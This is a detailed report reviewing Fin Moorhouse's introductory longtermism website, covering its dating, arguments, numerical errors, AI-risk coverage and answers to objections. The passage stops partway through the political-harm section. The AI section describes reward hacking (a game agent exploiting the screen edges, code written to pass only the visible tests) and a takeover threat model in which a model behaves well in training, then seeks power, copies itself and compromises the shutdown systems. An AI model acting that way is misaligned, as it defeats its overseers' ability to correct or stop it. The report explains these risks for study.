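# Longtermism.com: Fin Moorhouse's introductory guide to longtermism

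## What the site is and when it was made

Longtermism.com is a small website that introduces longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. Fin Moorhouse wrote it while he was a Research Scholar at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The site probably went online in late 2021. Moorhouse added to it in August 2022 or soon after, and seems to have made few changes since.

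The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word "longtermism" around 2017 for a line of thought that owed much to Nick Bostrom, Nick Beckstead and others. The usual argument is that future people matter morally as much as people alive now, that there could be a great many of them, and that people alive today can predictably affect how their lives go. Strong longtermism, which readers of Moorhouse's site do not have to accept, is the more demanding view that the long-term future is *the* key moral priority.

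Two other terms come up on almost every page. Effective altruism (EA) is a project and community that uses evidence and reason to find the best ways to do good, and acts on them. Its members work on global poverty and animal welfare as well as on the far future. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise, and existential risk is the risk of such an event. For example, a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived its arrival. A war that killed most people would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

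### The author and his reasons

Moorhouse studied philosophy at Cambridge before joining the Future of Humanity Institute. According to *Fin Moorhouse*, a short biography on the effective altruism movement's main website, he also worked there as a research assistant to Ord and hosted the podcast *Hear This Idea* with Luca Righetti. The institute, which Bostrom directed from its founding in 2005, closed in April 2024. Moorhouse posts as finm on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion board, where he lists two later jobs, as an analyst at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and as a Research Fellow at Forethought. He still held the Forethought post when he spoke at Harvard in April 2026. The Berkman Klein Center's *Fin Moorhouse* describes Forethought as a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI.

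According to the site's About page, Moorhouse made it because he had searched online for introductions to longtermism and was "surprised by how little already existed". He found that much of the existing material assumed the reader knew some philosophy or effective altruism, while the rest discussed longtermism at length "without carefully introducing it".

The complaint seems fair for 2021. Most of the general introductions in the short further reading list on the EA Forum's wiki entry for longtermism came out after that summer: Dylan Balfour wrote one for a philosophy teaching site in September 2021, Max Roser one for Our World in Data in March 2022, and MacAskill one for the BBC in August 2022. Before those, the list has a 2017 article by Benjamin Todd for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, and an essay by Moorhouse himself. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020)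 had reached a general audience, but it is a full-length book and mainly about existential risk.

Moorhouse thanks five people for advice and feedback: Avital Balwit, Spencer Becker-Kahn, MacAskill, Max Daniel and Stephen Clare. At least four of them have posted about longtermism on the EA Forum, and MacAskill helped name the idea. So people who already knew the subject well checked the guide before newcomers read it.

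### The pages

The short home page gives the three-part argument in a paragraph, describes longtermism as a "family of views" that is also a research programme, and links to four longer pages.

The introduction takes about ten minutes to read and has a section for each part of the argument. Near the top, Moorhouse suggests a *New York Times* interview with MacAskill and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for people who would rather listen or watch instead. The FAQ covers ten questions, starting with whether anyone can really influence the far future and ending with why longtermists seem to pay so little attention to climate change. Moorhouse warns there that not all of the questions have "agreed-upon, knock-down answers".

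The resources page is an annotated reading list of three books, about a dozen articles and other written introductions, talks and podcasts, and a few technical philosophy papers. A historical section begins with Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on saving and includes pieces by Winston Churchill and John von Neumann and a 1997 UNESCO declaration. The "get involved" page covers careers, research and donations, and names organisations for each. A separate About page has a statement of purpose, acknowledgements and an email address for criticism.

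### The essay of January 2021

Moorhouse's essay on the EA Forum's list is the work most closely related to the site, and he includes it in his own reading list without mentioning that he wrote it. It first appeared on the effective altruism movement's main website on 27 January 2021. Pablo Stafforini, a researcher in the same community, keeps an online bibliography with two entries for it under that date. The summary in the entry for *An introduction to longtermism* (Moorhouse, 2021) refers to "a set of ethical views concerned about protecting and improving the long ...". The entry for *Longtermism: An introduction* (Moorhouse, 2021) gives the familiar three ideas instead.

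Moorhouse evidently rewrote the piece without changing its date. *Introduction to longtermism*, a copy on the EA Forum, cites Holden Karnofsky's blog series on the "most important century", which began in July 2021. It also calls Alexander Berger co-CEO of the foundation Open Philanthropy, a post he took up in June 2021. The January date is therefore when the first version appeared, not when Moorhouse wrote the text that most people have read.

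The rewritten essay and the site share a good deal of prose. The paragraph that sets out the three ideas is almost the same in both, as are the opening thought experiment, in which a child steps on broken glass in a forest either 5 or 500 years from now, and a picture of deep time built from a coin, a postage stamp and an obelisk. They also shared a misprint, in which climate change is "a king of 'proof of concept'" for influencing the far future. Someone has since corrected it in the essay on the movement's website, but it remains on Longtermism.com.

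The figures for the size of the future differ, though, and not always to the site's advantage.

| | Longtermism.com | The rewritten essay |
|---|---|---|
| Average lifespan of a mammalian species | about 1 million years | 500,000 years |
| Time left to humanity on that basis | at least 200,000 years | about 200,000 years |
| Time for which Earth stays habitable | several hundred million years | about a billion years |
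| Future lives if humanity lasts for 1% of that time | at least a billion billion | at least a quadrillion |
| Future lives for each person who has lived so far | 10,000 | 10,000 |

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. In the essay, Moorhouse subtracts this from 500,000 years, which leaves 200,000. The site also gives 200,000, but it starts from a million years, which would leave 700,000. Its figure looks like a leftover from a draft that used 500,000. The site's estimate of future lives is more clearly wrong. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and 10,000 times that number is a quadrillion, the figure in the essay. The site gives a billion billion, which is a thousand times larger. The error doesn't undermine the argument, which needs only a very big number.

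Moorhouse also cut the harder material for the site. The essay argues against discounting, the practice of counting a benefit or harm for less the later it happens. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an injury 5 years away would matter about 2.3 million times as much as the same injury 500 years away (1.03^495; Moorhouse says "around 2 million"). He concludes that no such discount can be right for human welfare. The site's introduction makes the same point about time using only the broken glass example, without the arithmetic. Moorhouse also dropped the essay's formal statements of strong longtermism and moved most of its discussion of objections to the FAQ in simpler form.

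The definition changed as well. In the rewritten essay, Moorhouse defines longtermism as the view that having a good influence on the far future is "a key moral priority of our time", and the site's introduction uses nearly the same words. The home page instead defines it as the view that "we should be doing much more to protect future generations". This version compares what society does now with what it ought to do, so it could stop being true if governments and donors did enough. Moorhouse notes this feature in the essay when he discusses a similar definition by MacAskill. The home-page version is also easier to accept. Someone who wants tougher climate policy for their grandchildren's sake can agree that we should do much more for future generations and still doubt that the next million years should be among our top moral priorities.

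This is a sensible first sentence for a beginners' website, but a visitor can agree with the home page without accepting longtermism as philosophers usually define it. Moorhouse does not point out the difference. This report uses the "key moral priority" definition throughout.

### Dating the launch

No announcement of the site by Moorhouse or anyone else has turned up, so its date has to be inferred from the texts and other people's records of them.

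Stafforini's bibliography lists Moorhouse's *Frequently Asked Questions* under "Longtermism.com, 2021", with no month. In the site's introduction, Moorhouse writes that the UN secretary-general "recently announced an agenda" with new projects for future generations, and suggests that readers send proposals to a summit on the future in 2023. The agenda must be *Our Common Agenda*, which António Guterres published on 10 September 2021. If the passage was in the introduction from the start, the site went up after that date.

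The resources page is consistent with an autumn launch. According to its note on one of MacAskill's talks, he "is currently writing a book about this topic", due in 2022. MacAskill announced that book, *What We Owe the Future*, on the EA Forum on 30 March 2022 and released it on 16 August, according to the Forum. The note seems to have been written well before the announcement.

A post by Balwit, one of the five advisers, gives some further support. On 13 December 2021 she published *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a reply to two hostile essays by Phil Torres, and several of its sentences closely resemble sentences on the site. Both texts say that longtermist causes had received roughly $200 million a year "for the last couple of years", that philanthropists had committed about $20 billion, and that longtermists "can and do disagree" about the ideal amount. This much overlap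 is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the FAQ probably existed by then, at least in draft, though Balwit may have written some of the sentences first and shared them with Moorhouse.

Other parallels are weaker evidence. Both writers compare human history to a novel of which we may be on the first page, but Balwit credits that image to MacAskill's then unpublished book, and MacAskill was advising Moorhouse too. Balwit also refers her readers elsewhere for more on how longtermism relates to effective altruism, which is the subject of the FAQ's fifth question. The site would be a natural link there, but the shared subject isn't enough to show that she linked to it.

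The best estimate is that the site launched between mid-September and December 2021. Moorhouse may have added the lines about the UN to a site that was already up, in which case the launch could have been earlier in 2021. Or the year in the bibliography may be imprecise, and the site may have launched in early 2022. It was online by 14 July 2022, when the Internet Archive saved a copy of its FAQ.

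### Changes since

Moorhouse revised the site after launch. The resources page includes MacAskill's introduction for the BBC, from 8 August 2022, and a companion piece in the *New York Times* from 5 August. The page on getting involved recommends the Longtermism Fund, a donation fund whose EA Forum announcement is dated 11 August. These dates fall within the publicity for *What We Owe the Future*, which has its own entry near the top of the reading list, with a note on where to find the best interviews. Moorhouse most likely updated the site to prepare for the readers the book would bring.

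Moorhouse updated the guide by adding material without revising the old text. Its reading list therefore recommends *What We Owe the Future* as a finished book and, further down, describes MacAskill as still writing it.

Moorhouse probably reworded one line of the About page after July 2022. The line says that he was "at the time" a Research Scholar in Oxford, which suggests he had left the job. The notes to a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Fin Moorhouse*, still listed it as his current post that month.

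Nothing on the site with a known date is more recent than August 2022. Forethought's page *Fin Moorhouse* lists three papers that Moorhouse wrote with MacAskill in 2025, including *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, but none of them are on the site's reading list. The spending figures in the FAQ are still from 2021. The introduction still invites proposals for a UN summit in 2023, although the General Assembly decided in September 2022 to postpone it to 2024, and it took place that September.

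## The case the site makes and the place of AI risk in it

Moorhouse builds his introduction on three premises: future people matter, there could be an enormous number of them, and people alive today can predictably improve their lives. Someone who accepts the first two but thinks nobody can influence the far future has no reason to act differently. Moorhouse expects many readers to agree that future people matter "in the abstract", and he suggests that the third premise is the one that might turn them into longtermists.

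### Future people matter

The example of the broken glass in the forest comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit and is meant to show that a long delay makes the child's injury no less bad. Moorhouse adds a comparison with distance in space. If an old friend were having a hard time and wanted to talk on the phone, learning that they had travelled to another continent would make you no less inclined to help. He asks why it should matter when people are born if it doesn't matter where.

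Moorhouse accepts that we may have reasons to do more for people close to us, because they are friends or family or because we can help them more easily. He claims only that living later doesn't make a person matter less, and few moral philosophers would dispute that.

Moorhouse needs more than this, though, because preventing human extinction determines whether future people exist at all, whereas the child in the forest exists whether or not anyone buries the glass. You could think it wrong to injure a child in the 26th century and still see no loss if that century had no children. Whether that would be a loss is a question in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Moorhouse doesn't raise this question in the introduction. He writes that preventing an existential catastrophe makes it more likely that thousands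 of generations "get to live in the first place", and calls this "a clear positive impact".

### The future could be vast

Moorhouse estimates the length of the future first from the lifespans of other mammal species and then from how long the Earth will stay habitable. He also mentions settling other star systems but gives no figure for it. Several of his figures are wrong, including some he seems to have carried over from his 2021 essay.

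The mammal comparison implies that humanity has at least 200,000 years left, or 8,000 generations at 25 years each. Moorhouse writes "nearly 1,000", which would make each generation about 200 years long.

For the longer estimate, he supposes that humanity lasts for 1% of the Earth's habitable future, which he puts at several hundred million years, and gets around half a million generations. But 1% of 500 million years, for example, is 5 million years, or 200,000 generations. Half a million generations fits a habitable future of a billion years or a little more, which is close to the figure in the essay. In the site's picture of deep time, a 20-metre obelisk stands for the Earth's age of about 4.5 billion years and a 5-metre tree on top of it stands for the habitable future, which also puts that future at about 1.1 billion years. Moorhouse probably lowered the figure in the text and forgot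 to update the numbers that depended on it.

Moorhouse's total of a billion billion (10^18) future lives is a thousand times too large, even on his assumption that future centuries will have about as many people as recent ones. Roughly 10 billion births a century over 10 million years gives 10^15 lives.

The argument depends little on the exact numbers. At the same birth rate, even the shorter estimate of 200,000 years means about 20 trillion future people, or 170 times the roughly 117 billion who have ever lived. If each of them matters as much as someone alive today, most of the people who matter are still to come. The mistake about generations weakens Moorhouse's case, since the right number is eight times larger. A thousandfold error would matter if the case relied on multiplying future lives by a tiny chance of saving them, but Moorhouse says in the FAQ that longtermism doesn't rest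 on such calculations.

A long future is only worth protecting if the lives in it are worth living. Moorhouse cites the progress of the last two centuries as evidence that they could be. Extreme poverty fell from around 90% of people in 1820 to under 10% in 2015, and child mortality fell from over 40% to under 5%. This progress is a reason for hope about the next century or two, but weak evidence about the next 200,000 years. Moorhouse acknowledges that the future could be bad, with stagnation, endless conflict or a very stable totalitarian regime, but argues that this would make improving it more important.

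### Our actions can influence it

Moorhouse's first example is climate change, as a "proof of concept". Carbon dioxide can stay in the atmosphere for tens of thousands of years, and people know how to emit less of it, so at least one choice made today has predictable effects in the very distant future. It is a sensible first example for general readers, who already accept the science.

Moorhouse next uses nuclear war to introduce the idea of an existential catastrophe. He describes the first nuclear test in July 1945, the growth of arsenals to tens of thousands of warheads, and the possibility of a "nuclear winter" in which crops fail around the world. Nuclear war is one of the weaker examples of a threat to humanity's whole future, and he now seems to think so too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill judge a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely even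 after a full-scale exchange with today's arsenals, although much larger arsenals would change that. Ord likewise said in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, that scientists know of no way an all-out war with current weapons could lead to human extinction.

Moorhouse bases his concern about engineered pandemics on the falling cost of reading and making DNA. The first project to map a human genome took about 15 years and half a billion dollars. When he was writing, a laboratory could sequence one in under an hour, or for around $1,000, and the price of making DNA had fallen by a factor of more than 1,000. He infers that someone who wants to build a dangerous pathogen will face fewer and fewer obstacles.

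Moorhouse next discusses AI, then two ways to influence the future other than preventing a disaster. People could reform institutions to represent future generations, through national committees, new voting methods or international bodies. They could also work against value lock-in, where one set of values or one regime becomes fixed for a very long time. Moorhouse argues that values are unusually open to influence during periods of rapid change and then become difficult to change, and that we are living in such a period.

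### The paragraph on AI

The introduction is around 3,000 words long and spends about 200 of them on AI, more than on any other single risk. Moorhouse begins with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, as an example of the experts warning about advanced AI. He writes that such experts think it "entirely plausible" that general-purpose AI will surpass human ability within our lifetimes or our children's.

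He then compares people with other primates. Humans have almost complete control over them, to the point of keeping them in zoos, because of our intelligence, not because of greater strength or any particular wish to subjugate them. He asks whether we can be sure that things will go well if we build machines that are to us as we are to other primates. Those machines might end up with the wrong values. AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend, is difficult, and failing at it "could effectively mean losing control over the long-term future".

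The comparison, which Russell calls the gorilla problem, suits beginners because it needs no technical knowledge. It also illustrates how machines could be dangerous without hating people, since humans have pushed gorillas towards extinction mostly by wanting their land for something else.

But the gorilla analogy supports only half of the conclusion. It gives a reason to think that much more intelligent beings would get their way if their aims conflicted with ours, but it doesn't show that such a conflict is likely. Gorillas didn't design humans, whereas people design and train AI systems and can test them before release. Moorhouse links high intelligence to bad values with only a "therefore". A sceptical reader could fairly ask why engineers would give a machine the wrong values.

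The usual answer is that engineers don't write a system's values into it. Ord explained this in a podcast interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), at about the right level for the site's audience. A language model first learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of human text, which makes it good at imitation but gives it no real aims. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Ord recalled a game-playing system that kept hopping back and forth over the edge of the screen. Each crossing brought up a new map and sometimes put a prize within easy reach, so this earned more points per minute than playing properly. Newer models do much the same with code. A model that can see the three tests its program must pass may write a program that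 passes those three and does nothing else.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, explains how AI models could go from cheating on tests to taking over. People now look for bad behaviour and train models out of it, but this stops working once models can do things people can't notice or understand. A system with goals of its own would then have a reason to behave well in training and seek power afterwards. By the time anyone found out, it might have copied itself widely and compromised the systems meant to shut it down.

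Russell and Ord had both published versions of this argument before 2021, so Moorhouse could have summarized it in two or three sentences. Without that summary, readers who see "wrong values" are likely to think of a villain or a careless programmer.

### AI in the FAQ's answer on climate change

Just after the AI paragraph, Moorhouse says that AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons may not be the greatest threats to humanity's future. He chose them to illustrate that hardly anyone could have imagined these dangers a century ago and that new technologies may bring more.

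This is hard to reconcile with the last answer in the FAQ, where Moorhouse explains why longtermists seem to pay little attention to climate change. There he does rank the risks, using Ord's estimates of the chance that each causes an existential catastrophe in the next century. The estimate is about 1 in 1,000 for climate change, 30 times that for engineered pandemics and "very roughly 100 times" for misaligned AI. Ord's original figures are below, with the changes he described in *The Precipice Revisited*.

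| Risk | Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) | Change by February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |

Moorhouse leaves nuclear war out of the comparison. Ord gave it the same figure as climate change, so the size of the risk can't explain why longtermists would put nuclear weapons ahead of climate change. The explanation has to come from Moorhouse's other argument, that an extra contribution is likely to achieve more on a neglected problem, meaning one that receives few resources. He reports that the world invests about $1 trillion a year in green technology and other ways of limiting climate change, and that nonprofits spend around $10 billion. Nonprofit spending on pandemic preparedness was under $100 million in 2019.

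On these figures, engineered pandemics pose 30 times the existential risk and get a hundredth of the nonprofit money, so they carry 3,000 times as much risk per dollar. An extra dollar would not necessarily do 3,000 times as much good, because some problems are harder to make progress on than others. The numbers are also very rough. Ord asked readers to treat his estimates as showing "the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). Moorhouse keeps some of this caution by calling the AI figure a guess. Still, a gap of 30 or 100 times is large enough that considerable error in the figures would not close it.

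Moorhouse gives no spending figure for AI, and none of the ten questions in the FAQ is about it. The introduction describes AI as one of several dangers and perhaps not the biggest. Ord's view that it is the biggest by a wide margin appears only at the end of the FAQ, in an answer about something else.

Moorhouse may have done this on purpose. He worries in the introduction that longtermism sounds "too much like sci-fi", and in 2021 most newcomers would have found climate change a much more natural concern than AI. Some well-informed people felt that way for years afterwards, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that until recently climate change made him more anxious than AI did. But a guide to what longtermists think should tell readers plainly which risk many of them think is largest.

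### What has dated

The timescale in the AI paragraph has dated most. It refers to "the lifetimes of our children", which could stretch past 2100. In July 2026, Ord told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, though he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. By transformative AI, he meant AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that had at least doubled the pace of scientific progress. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* gives his 80% range as 3 to 100 years.

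Other forecasters expect it sooner, and one of the best known is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. According to Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026), Kokotajlo's forecasts imply a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term and a 35% chance during the next. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, also forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In 2026 he moved his median for that from late 2029 to mid 2028. Moorhouse's wording is compatible with all of these forecasts, but it does not suggest that transformative AI might be only a few years away.

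Estimates of the danger have changed less clearly. In 2024 Ord declined to replace his estimate of 1 in 10, saying that he had rounded his figures heavily and none of the risks had changed much. He was somewhat reassured by the shift from game-playing systems to language models, which were not inherently agents and had been trained on a great deal of writing about human values. By the 2025 interview he thought reinforcement learning was making AI systems into agents again. He also considered the case for AI risk less speculative than in 2020, though he noted that some able people in the field still thought it overblown.

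The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes a higher estimate from Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Ord's 1 in 10 covered a century and included catastrophes that leave survivors. Harford suspects people of making such numbers up. Nobody can derive them from past cases, but they are still useful evidence of how worried the people closest to the technology are.

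If Hubinger is even roughly right, AI threatens people alive now. Moorhouse presents it mainly as a danger to the long-term future, but the case for working on AI risk no longer depends on future generations. Gowers notes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the present population.

Moorhouse's view of the problem has also broadened. In the introduction, the task is to solve alignment. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and MacAskill argue that alignment isn't all that matters, because AI could cause a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while by their estimate the research effort available from AI was growing at least 25-fold a year. Once AI matches human researchers, total research effort would rise sharply. They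 calculate that a 600-fold increase over a decade would be enough to produce a century's worth of progress in that time, and in their conservative scenario the increase is ten million-fold. Slow physical experiments would limit the speedup, but they still think progress this fast is more likely than not. Ord is more doubtful. He told Wiblin that AI systems improving themselves probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds the possibility credible enough to prepare for.

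In a decade like that, a perfectly obedient AI could be dangerous too. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them, and an automated army would remove that check. A regime could also copy the values of its AI supporters unchanged from one generation of machines to the next. On the website, AI and value lock-in are separate examples, and the lock-in passage mentions AI only as one of several new technologies, whereas in the 2025 paper AI is the main reason to expect lock-in.

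A June 2025 page from Forethought, where Moorhouse now works, still uses the home page's definition of longtermism and its three premises. Forethought adds that rapid AI progress strengthens the case because it may force decisions that are hard to reverse.

The larger change is in what counts as success. Most of the dangers in the introduction would destroy humanity's future or make it bad. In the series *Better Futures*, which includes Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) argues that a future could delight almost everyone alive today and still fall far short of what was possible. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century and, if it survives, a future 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 80% of the missing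 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views. He also admits that nobody knows how easy it is to improve the quality of the distant future, so he ranks that work alongside preventing extinction and not above it.

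## How the site answers objections

Moorhouse warns at the top of the FAQ that not all of his answers are conclusive. Some clear up simple misunderstandings, but those on sacrifice, tiny probabilities and political harm are less secure. The FAQ also omits a few of the objections that philosophers take most seriously.

### The easier questions

Moorhouse first addresses whether anyone can predictably improve the distant future. He points out that carving your name into hard stone might have an effect that lasts thousands of years, but a trivial one. For important effects, he returns to the introduction's examples of cutting carbon emissions and preventing existential catastrophes. These examples are enough to answer someone who thinks we can't influence the far future at all.

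Moorhouse next addresses why people are only now taking up longtermism if it is so obvious. He replies that scientists worked out only fairly recently how much time may lie ahead, and that nobody had the means to destroy humanity before nuclear weapons. He adds that many moral views that now seem obvious, such as opposition to slavery, had few advocates for a long time.

Moorhouse says longtermism follows from most versions of utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the most wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. He says people can also arrive at longtermism from a sense of duty to past generations, who handed on what they had, but he admits that reasons of this kind may "fall a little short" of making the long-term future a key moral priority.

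On animals and nature, Moorhouse says longtermists talk about humanity because only humans can plan for moral reasons, not because only humans matter. By "human potential" he means all the futures humans could choose, including ones that go well for animals. He doesn't consider that a long human future might contain vast numbers of suffering animals, as factory farms do today, which would make humanity's survival less obviously good.

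Finally, some people think humanity will go extinct soon anyway. Moorhouse replies that this defeats longtermism only if nobody can do anything about it, and that humans must be able to reduce risks that humans cause. The second claim is too hasty, because people caused the nuclear arms race and no single group could stop it. Still, the objector would have to show that nothing can help, which is hard.

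### Demandingness and the spending figures

One objection is that if the future matters as much as longtermists think, there may be no limit to what people alive today should give up for it. Moorhouse concedes that strong versions of longtermism might imply this, but says longtermism is also compatible with strict limits on what any one generation has to sacrifice. He calls the discussion "largely moot", because the world spends close to nothing on protecting the long-run future.

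Moorhouse's figures of $200 million a year for longtermist causes (less than 0.001% of world income) and $20 billion in pledges date from 2021, and both are now far too low. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists the main funders of AI safety. Their donations add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, with a little double counting. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The 2026 estimate for AI safety alone is around nine times what all longtermist causes got in 2021, or roughly 0.0015% of world income, although some of these donors are thinking mainly of people alive today.

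Pledges have grown too. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 share sale price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the share sales of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to longtermist causes, since charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share.

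Even so, $1.50 in every $100,000 is very little, and Moorhouse is right that society could do much more without hardship. But people who find longtermism too demanding often worry about how much they would have to do themselves. Learning that the world spends little doesn't help someone decide whether to give away a tenof their salary, or half. If anything, low spending makes the problem worse, because an extra dollar does more good when few other people are giving.

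Moorhouse gives a better answer further down, where he says that every dollar spent on biosecurity could have gone to fighting malaria, that reducing poverty might be another key priority, and that he can't settle how to weigh these priorities in a "humble FAQ".

### Tiny probabilities and the time of perils

Critics suspect that longtermists reach their conclusions by multiplying the value of an enormous future by a minuscule chance of affecting it. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for basing decisions on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Moorhouse illustrates the worry with asteroids. A collision that would wipe out humanity this century is extremely unlikely, but the stakes are so large that a longtermist might still want to spend heavily on asteroid defence.

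Moorhouse replies that the risks longtermists worry about most are "unacceptably, unsustainably high", and that people can reduce their probability by more than a tiny amount. Much of the work also helps in the near term. For example, preparing for the worst pandemics also helps with milder ones.

If Ord is roughly right that the total existential risk this century is 1 in 6, this answers the charge as Moorhouse states it. A single donor still changes the odds very little, but so does a single voter in an election. High risk creates a different difficulty, though, because if it stays high, humanity probably won't last long and there is much less future to protect.

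The philosopher David Thorstad works this out in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Suppose that each century of human life has value *v* and that the chance of extinction in each century is *r*. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

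This comes to only five centuries' worth of value if the risk is 1 in 6, but 999 centuries' worth if the risk is 1 in 1,000.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a tenth and leave later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century goes up by 0.1*r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the expected ones after it. The gain is 0.1*r* × *v*/*r*, or 0.1*v*, whatever *r* is. When the risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival more, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel.

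A gain of 0.1*v* is about ten years of life for everyone on Earth, which could justify a lot of spending. But it is no longer astronomical, and small contributions look much less valuable. For example, cutting the risk by a trillionth would be worth less than one year of one person's life. Thorstad finds that other changes to the model don't raise the gain enough. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, the gain at a risk of 1 in 6 is still only 0.6*v*.

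Reducing existential risk is worth much more under the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk is unusually high now and will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 500 per century afterwards. The safer future is worth 499*v*, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 1/60 to the chance of reaching it. The gain is about 8.3*v*, or 83 times as much as before. The table applies Thorstad's formula to other cases, all with a risk of 1 in 6 per century until the danger passes.

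| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.7*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 500 | 8.3*v* | 4.1*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 1 in 10,000 | 167*v* | 80*v* | 5.3*v* |

The risk therefore has to fall soon and by a large amount. Moorhouse mentions this idea in his answer on predictability, where he reports Ord's view that humanity could end a period of "unprecedented and unsustainable risk". But he doesn't explain why the risk would then stay low, and he leaves the idea out of his answer on tiny probabilities, even though that answer depends on it.

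Several people have tried to defend it. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad replies that they give few details, and that even uniting the world's countries would not be enough. Some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so a world government would have at most 20 times as much reason to protect everyone as those countries do.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments. However, in Aschenbrenner's model, the danger comes from consumption, whereas most of the risk that worries longtermists comes from new technology. He also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, which they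 plainly don't.

Others suggest settling other planets. This would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 this century. A hostile AI that had taken over the Earth would probably go on to take over the settlements too.

The most promising defence is that AI itself could end the time of perils, but Thorstad leaves it to a footnote, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of work on existential risk, has said that if people get AI right, other risks become "much more manageable". Some of the danger from AI may also come only from building the first machines far more capable than people, so if that goes well, the risk could drop even if nobody becomes wiser. But an AI able to prevent every future catastrophe would need enormous power over people, and could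 cause the value lock-in that Moorhouse warns against.

None of these defences shows that the risk will fall, but a longtermist doesn't need to be certain that it will. Someone who gives the 1 in 500 case a 10% chance, and otherwise expects constant risk, should value the cut at about 0.9*v*, nine times the constant-risk figure. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog likewise argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires a near-zero chance that risk will fall to almost nothing. Thorstad has granted that, on many assumptions, reducing existential risk has astronomical value even if the chance of a strong time of perils is only one in a million.

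David Thorstad answers that no single objection has to defeat longtermism, because several together can reduce the estimated value of longtermist work by orders of magnitude. For example, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) argues that longtermists neglect how populations change. Birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer, so future centuries may hold far fewer people than the planet could support.

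Relying on a one-in-a-million chance would also bring back the fanaticism that Moorhouse says longtermism avoids. His reply works for readers who think the risk is reasonably likely to fall, but he gives little reason to think so.

### Political harm

If almost any sacrifice is worth making for a vast future, someone might use longtermism to justify terrible acts. Émile Torres, a former longtermist who published as Phil Torres at the time, made this criticism in two essays in 2021. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, for the magazine Current Affairs, Torres quotes a calculation by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves that, if 100 trillion people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. In *Against longtermism*, Torres argues that putting humanity's potential above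 everything else could make extreme harm to people alive today more likely.

Both essays draw on the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. In his example, the US president learns that someone in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of building a weapon that would end humanity, and considers destroying the whole country to stop them. The attack would kill about 84 million people and save 8,000 in expectation, if only people alive now are counted. Including a quadrillion future people raises the expected number saved to a billion.

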